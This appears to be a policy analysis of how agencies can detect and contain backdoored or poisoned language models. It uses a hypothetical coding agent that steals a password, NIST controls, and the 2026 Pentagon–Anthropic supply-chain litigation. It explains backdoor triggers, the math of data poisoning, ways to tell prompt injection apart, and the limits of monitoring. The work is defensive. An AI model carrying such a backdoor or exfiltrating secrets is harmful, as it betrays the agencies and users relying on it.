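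Inspection under SR-10 is meant "to detect tampering", and Boyens and colleagues say that critical components, at least, should be inspected "prior to use and periodically thereafter". NIST's notes on the control, as given in myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, cover both physical and logical tampering and list warning signs such as a change of packaging, specifications, factory or seller. For a model, comparable signs would be a new file format, an altered chat template or a different account posting the weights.

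Inspection works well on the parts of a model that people can read. In case (a), comparing the chat template, the supplied Python code and the architecture with the developer's originals would expose a backdoor added to any of them. To find a backdoor in the weights, an inspector has to rely on a scanner, and scanners are least reliable on subtle backdoors in large language models.

The name of RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, is misleading here. An ordinary vulnerability scanner compares the software on a computer with a list of known flaws, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has reported. SP 800-161 defines the control more broadly, as maintaining "a continuous state of awareness" of weaknesses in suppliers, their products and the raw inputs they provide. Those inputs include training data, but an agency can't monitor training data it has no access to.

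This control becomes valuable once a researcher publishes a warning about the base model. The agency can act the same day if its inventory lists that model and not just the vendor's product name. But a convincing warning may be hard to write. The standard that SP 800-161 uses for vulnerability reports includes a proof of concept and steps for reproducing the flaw. A researcher can supply both after reconstructing the trigger, but not from a scanner's score alone.

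### Sampling the training data

An agency with enough influence over the developer might ask to inspect the training data as well as the model. Inspectors could not read all of it, so they would take a random sample, as they might with a shipment of chips.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues give the numbers for a test case. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, the dataset contained D documents, where

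D = 260,000,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155 million

Of these, 250 were poisoned. The chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − 250/D)^n

A sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1.6 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would need to read about 1.85 million documents. At a minute each, which is fast for texts of more than a thousand words, that would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

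Even this assumes that the inspector recognises a poisoned document on sight. Normal-looking code with one bad coding practice is much harder to spot than gibberish. An inspector who misses half the poisoned documents needs a sample twice as large, about 3.7 million documents.

The result depends heavily on the share of poisoned documents, as these examples show.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
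|---|---|---|
| 250 of 155 million pretraining documents | 0.00016% | About 1.85 million |
| 155,000 of 155 million pretraining documents | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 90 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 0.09% | About 3,300 |
| 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 5% | About 60 |

Sampling is therefore a more reasonable check on fine-tuning data. The vendor in this purchase has its own fine-tuning dataset, and a small team could read a few thousand examples from it in a week or two.

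The second row matters for the coding agent too, because teaching a model to steal a password may take more poisoned data than teaching it to produce gibberish. The experiment that planted an attacker's command in agents used 0.1 per cent poisoned data. At that share, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten poisoned ones. The figure of 1.85 million may therefore be too pessimistic for this kind of backdoor. But nobody has established how few documents it needs, so an agency can't base its sample size on the assumption that the attacker used more poisoned documents than necessary.

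Software could check all 155 million documents instead of a sample. A filter that caught 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 155,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 690 would be poisoned. Developers could delete all the flagged documents without reading them, since they would lose only 0.1 per cent of their data. Filtering is therefore a sensible precaution for the developer, but it gives the agency little evidence about a model that is already trained.

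All of these calculations require access to the data, which few commercial developers provide. In case (c), a dishonest developer could also hand over a clean dataset instead of the one it used.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

The password left the agency because the agent could read it, could connect to an outside server and did both before anyone noticed. The agency can change all three conditions without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, and the same measures work in cases (a), (b) and (c).

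**Least privilege (AC-6)** means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The SP 800-161 advice on this control concerns people from outside the organisation, such as consultants and suppliers. Boyens and colleagues want the organisation to define exactly what these people can reach, for how long, how often and by which methods. The federal standard they quote for the access controls also covers "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", which describes an AI coding agent well.

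For the benefits website, the agency could give the agent its own account and a working copy of one repository at a time. The real database password would stay in a separate system that supplies it only when the finished website starts, so the agent would never need to see it. If the agent has to log in somewhere, it could use a temporary pass that works for one repository and expires after an hour, so a thief who got the pass would have little time to use it.

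In the coding-assistant demonstration by Fogel and colleagues, the stolen data included a login token for the victim's development environment, which would have let the attacker in as an authenticated user. The software creates such tokens while it runs, so an agency that only searched its repositories for stray passwords would miss them.

**Boundary protection (SC-7)** covers communications at a system's edges. SP 800-161 mostly discusses the boundaries between an agency's systems and its suppliers'. For the coding agent, the most important rule limits outgoing traffic. The agency can block all connections from the agent's machine by default and allow only those it needs, perhaps to the server that runs the model and an internal store of approved software libraries. The backdoor could still activate and the agent could still read a password, but it could not connect to the attacker's server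 to send it.

The agent can still send stolen data to an approved destination. If it is allowed to publish to an outside code-hosting site, for instance, it could put a password in a file there. The agency should therefore approve as few destinations as possible and inspect what the agent sends to them.

The rule also has to cover the machines where staff try out new code. In the demonstration, the login token was sent from the browser of the person who opened the finished application, so blocking the agent's connections would not have stopped it. The agency would also have needed to review the code before anyone ran it.

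The agency has a bigger problem if the vendor or the developer hosts the model, because everything the agent reads goes to the host's servers during normal operation. A dishonest host doesn't need a backdoor to collect a password that the agent has opened, and SC-7 can't block the connection without disabling the product. The agency's main protection is then to keep secrets away from the agent.

**Monitoring (SI-4)** comes closest of all the controls to describing a backdoor. SP 800-161 says it includes watching for "malicious code implanted during software development and set to activate after deployment". A monitor can record which files the agent opens, which commands it runs and which connections it tries to make, without understanding the model's weights. For example, if an agent opens a password file while correcting the spelling on a web page, that is suspicious whatever the reason.

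The limits on outgoing connections make monitoring more useful. If the agent has no legitimate reason to contact an unknown server, a single blocked attempt deserves investigation and may be the first evidence of the backdoor. The agency can also leave false passwords in the repositories and set an alarm for any attempt to use them. NIST's catalogue covers planting data of this kind in control SI-20, Tainting.

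An alarm could mean that the model has a backdoor, but a sound model might also have obeyed an instruction someone hid in the repository. To distinguish this prompt injection from a backdoor, investigators can give the same files to agents built on unrelated models. If several of them also try to send out the password, the cause is probably prompt injection. If only the suspect model does so, and the text contains no recognisable instruction, a backdoor becomes much more likely. In that case, the agency would have found the trigger, evidence that most of the other controls couldn't provide.

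A rough calculation shows how the limits combine:

P(theft) = P(activation) × P(useful password within reach) × P(message gets out)

Suppose the backdoor has a 50 per cent chance of activating within a year. If the agent can always reach a useful password and send it out, the chance of theft is also 50 per cent. If least privilege leaves a useful password within reach only one time in ten, and the network rules let only one message in ten through, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the two limits may fail together if one careless administrator sets up both. But an agency can test its network rules and file permissions in an afternoon, and it can't test any part of the model that quickly.

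These measures contain theft much better than sabotage. A backdoored agent can insert a security hole into the benefits website by editing files it is supposed to edit, without contacting anyone. Only a review of its work would catch this, either by a person or by a second agent whose base model has a separate origin. Boyens and colleagues recommend this kind of variety under SC-29 (heterogeneity), because a compromised component then affects only the part of a system that uses it.

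### The Atlantic Council's objection

The Atlantic Council report argues that organisations should match each data component of an AI system with existing security practices and note where those practices fall short. It names two gaps. Poisoned training data requires filtering that current measures don't cover well, and backdoors in neural networks need protections "beyond the realm of traditional IT data security".

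The coding-agent example supports this with respect to finding the backdoor. Five of the ten controls would probably expose it in case (a), but none would do so reliably in cases (b) and (c) before the agent went into use. The controls that work best compare a file with a trusted original, and no clean original exists in those two cases.

The Atlantic Council also recommends a "know your supplier" approach, in which organisations make sure that everyone in their AI supply chain follows good security practices. This is worth doing, and an honest developer with good filters may well keep more poisoned pages out of its training data. But the approach doesn't help the agency recognise a developer that filters badly without knowing it, and a dishonest developer with excellent security could still pass.

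A defender of SP 800-161 could reply that the objection is based on a misunderstanding of the framework's purpose, which is to help an organisation rank its risks, decide where to spend money and limit the damage when something goes wrong. Its controls don't assume that the organisation can find every hidden flaw. Boyens and colleagues describe the choice of controls as "risk-based" and expect it to depend on the threats an organisation faces, the work it does and the information it handles. The base text of SR-3 includes controls to "limit the harm or consequences from supply chain-related events". Under SA-8, on engineering principles, managers have to approve any risk that the safeguards don't fully remove.

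Two of the worked scenarios in SP 800-161 reflect the same attitude. In one, a program manager and an engineer replace expensive network equipment with cheaper parts, and there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody notices before the parts fail. The fictional company concludes that better testing alone can't make the risk acceptable. It combines better test equipment with training, approval of changes and, where a project needs them, backup components.

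The other scenario is closer to a backdoor. A disgruntled employee of a contractor hides malicious code in a traffic control system and resigns. The contractor investigates the first disruptions, assumes they come from an ordinary bug and never finds the code. Boyens and colleagues list safeguards costing $2.5 million that lower the likelihood of such an attack from high to low. The impact stays high, and the company accepts the remaining risk as moderate.

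In this scenario, the likelihood falls from high to low because the company controls who can change the code, has colleagues review it and runs automatic checks on it. Those safeguards need code that people can read. Nobody can review a model's weights in the same way, so an agency that copied the scenario for a model would have no good reason to lower its estimate. The Atlantic Council is right that something is missing here, and NIST is preparing AI-specific overlays to its controls.

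The agency can't estimate how likely it is that the coding agent has a backdoor, but it can limit the impact by making sure that a stolen password gives access to very little. Its C-SCRM plan should treat likelihood and impact separately. A plan may accurately mark SR-4, SR-11 and SI-7 as "implemented", but an official who reads this as evidence that the model has no backdoor may approve access to the live benefits database that the agency would otherwise have refused.

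## What other federal guidance and purchasing rules add

The main chapters of SP 800-161 don't mention machine learning, but a separate, voluntary NIST report deals directly with poisoned data and backdoors. Federal law also lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products, and contractors must comply. However, the Pentagon can do this without testing the supplier's model, as it did in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude.

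### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) provides common names for attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. An agency could use these identifiers in contracts and incident reports to help prevent later disputes with vendors over what "poisoning" means.

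For generative AI, the taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning as both an integrity violation and a privacy breach. A backdoored coding agent could violate integrity by inserting a security hole into a website, or breach privacy by sending out a password.

The index could mislead an agency that used it as a checklist. Its list of supply chain attacks includes only model poisoning, which fits case (c), although the chapter on those attacks also covers the data poisoning behind case (b). NIST notes on the report's web page that the first page of the index contains an error, which it plans to correct in a future revision.

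Vassilev and colleagues write that AI has the supply chain problems of ordinary software and some new ones. Developers depend on third parties to collect and score data, train models, and build plugins. They also warn that a backdoor in a base model can survive a buyer's fine-tuning and further safety training. An agency can cite the report when a vendor claims that fine-tuning has made an inherited model safe.

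For prevention, Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking downloaded datasets against published hashes. Filters may remove some poisoned examples, but finding them in a large collection "may be very difficult". Ordinary vulnerability scanning helps with some risks, but detecting a poisoned model requires new methods. They mention looking inside the model for features that correspond to a backdoor and detecting triggers in incoming inputs. They don't recommend a particular tool or give an error rate that a buyer could write into an acceptance test.

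Their most useful suggestion for a buyer is to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system so that malicious output can do little harm. This supports the limits on access and outgoing traffic that worked best in the coding-agent example, and an agency can apply it without the supplier's help.

The report is voluntary. It also says that it creates no legal defence, so a vendor can't escape liability just by showing that it followed the advice. An agency that wants to hold a vendor to any of the advice has to put the relevant parts in the contract. The agency must also decide how much risk to accept, because the report makes no recommendation on that.

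### The "any lawful use" clause

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this instruction and the surrounding dispute with Anthropic.

The provision covers what the department may do with a model. A right to use the model for any lawful purpose doesn't give the department access to the training data or reveal who trained the base model. It also doesn't make a hidden trigger easier to find.

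Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

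On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic.

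### Two laws for excluding a supplier

In early March, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems. The second is 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
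| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Condition for exclusion | Less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | Less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available |
| Anthropic's challenge | Successful, 27 August 2026 | Unsuccessful, 25 September 2026 |

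Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the secretary must consult officials, make written findings and explain the decision to Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. As the courts and lawyers in the case describe them, neither procedure includes a test of the product.

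A backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier fits both definitions. Congress passed the first law partly because it feared that suppliers would introduce malicious code into military systems.

Case (b) is less clear. The person who poisoned a web page could be an adversary even if the developer was honest, so the wording of both laws may allow the exclusion of that developer's model. The Anthropic cases didn't raise this question. Such an exclusion would remove a model known to be poisoned, but competing models trained on the same pages could stay in use.

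### The arguments for and against excluding Anthropic

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the contract talks. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and sought a role in approving operations, then become hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology in military operations. None of these complaints about the company's conduct describes a change in Claude.

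The best argument for the Pentagon is that commanders need to know their software will carry out a lawful order, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks. If a model that supports a missile defence system refused at the wrong moment, people could die. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

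Anthropic replied that its two restrictions were openly stated contract terms. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it thought existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It believed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's supposed role in approving operations. Michael later said he meant a proposal at a December 2025 meeting, under which the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage terms. Michael's complaint about military operations referred to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive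 to a contractor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In 2025 the government also authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The two restrictions were already in force, and the department had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026. By then relations with Anthropic had broken down, but the model had not become more dangerous.

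### Whether the Pentagon alleged a technical compromise

The Pentagon suggested that Claude could contain backdoors, but the record before Lin contained no claim that anyone had found one. The government's account of the danger also changed during the case:

1. On 2 March, Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".
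2. On 17 March, he told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.
3. On 24 March, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.
4. At the summary judgment stage, government lawyers said the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

Lin took the early claims to mean that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. A backdoor learned in training works without such access. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't view the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down, and the government didn't rebut this. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train and deliver a new model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

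The later argument about poisoned updates is technically more serious because it describes case (c). Lin noted that the government's record didn't explain why tests before deployment wouldn't be enough. One explanation is that those tests use realistic prompts and compare the model's answers with earlier results and human responses, so they would probably miss a rare trigger.

But this explanation applies to every supplier of large language models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The remaining difference was that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic. Distrust can justify closer inspection, since a supplier's intentions affect how likely it is to plant a backdoor. But the government gave no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product.

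Lin found that a private contractor's due diligence report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, provided no evidence of the risks the Pentagon claimed. Nothing else in the government's record described, even in general terms, how the supposed backdoors would work.

The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat in his memo, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. White House officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. The long phase-out is weaker evidence against the Pentagon's claims. An agency that suspected a working backdoor would want the model removed quickly, but removing it overnight could have disrupted military work.

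### Two courts, two results

On 27 August, Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She held that the law targets covert acts and hacking, and that an open disagreement about contract terms is neither. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process.

The Pentagon had broken its own procedures as well. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment that the under secretary for intelligence was supposed to provide. The department had also said that less intrusive measures weren't available, but it hadn't discussed any. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose a different AI vendor.

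The challenge to the section 4713 exclusion went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court ruled against the company in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

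The outcome depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority didn't think the word required a bad motive. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this enough to count as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depended on what the company did. They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because section 3252 is narrower.

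The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. In the California case, the Pentagon's main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency considered the refusals malicious.

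By this stage the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. All developers of commercial models train them, and most can replace them with new versions.

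Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious conduct listed beside it. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The government could call that company a supply chain risk because it can deny access to its product.

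A trained refusal is very different from a backdoor with a secret trigger. Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions, and a tester can find a refusal by asking the model to do the task. Under the majority's reading, refusals and backdoors both fall in the same legal category, so an official who hears only that a supplier is a "supply chain risk" can't tell which one the government means.

The broad reading could still help a government that finds a real backdoor, because intent can be hard to prove, as it was with DeepSeek's insecure code. If the law required proof of malice, a supplier could blame poisoned web data and remain eligible for contracts. But the narrower reading may not require that proof either, because both laws refer to the risk of sabotage. Lin asked for an "articulable basis" to suspect it, and a reconstructed trigger that worked only on one supplier's model might well provide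 one.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises its argument that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

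For now, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### What contractors have to do

FAR 52.204-30, a purchasing clause, applies an exclusion to individual contracts by prohibiting contractors from supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The Pentagon can also change existing contracts to name Anthropic, and many defence contractors have been asked to certify that they don't use its products.

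Contractors may not know which software the clause covers. National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting tool built on Claude that supports a contract only indirectly, or a company-wide program that includes Claude. To answer, a contractor must first know which of its software uses Claude. This can be hard to find out, as it was for Cursor's customers with Composer 2.

An exclusion order therefore gives contractors a strong reason to ask vendors which models are in the products they sell. The answers would help an agency trace affected products if one of those models has a backdoor. This side effect may be the most useful thing exclusion orders do about learned backdoors.

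### Replacing one unexamined model with another

An exclusion reduces the risk of a backdoor only if the replacement is less likely to have one:

reduction in risk = P(backdoor in the excluded model) − P(backdoor in its replacement)

Suppose an agency estimates a 1 in 500 chance that its current model contains a backdoor and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the replacement does. Switching would halve the risk. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 for both models, switching would not reduce the risk. These numbers are invented. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, which suggests that any difference would have to come from the suppliers' intentions.

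The developer's intentions don't matter when somebody else has altered the file. They also make little difference when web pages are poisoned, because honest developers who train on the same parts of the web are exposed to the same pages.

An exclusion makes the most sense in case (c), when the government has good reason to believe that a supplier is hostile. It can then act without examining the model or finding the trigger, which might be impossible to find. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each system that used Claude, which would have been slower and more expensive.

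CAISI's staff evaluate a model by running it and reporting what it does, but they haven't published a search for backdoors. An agency that has to replace an excluded model would need this kind of test evidence about the new model, and the same limits on what it can access.
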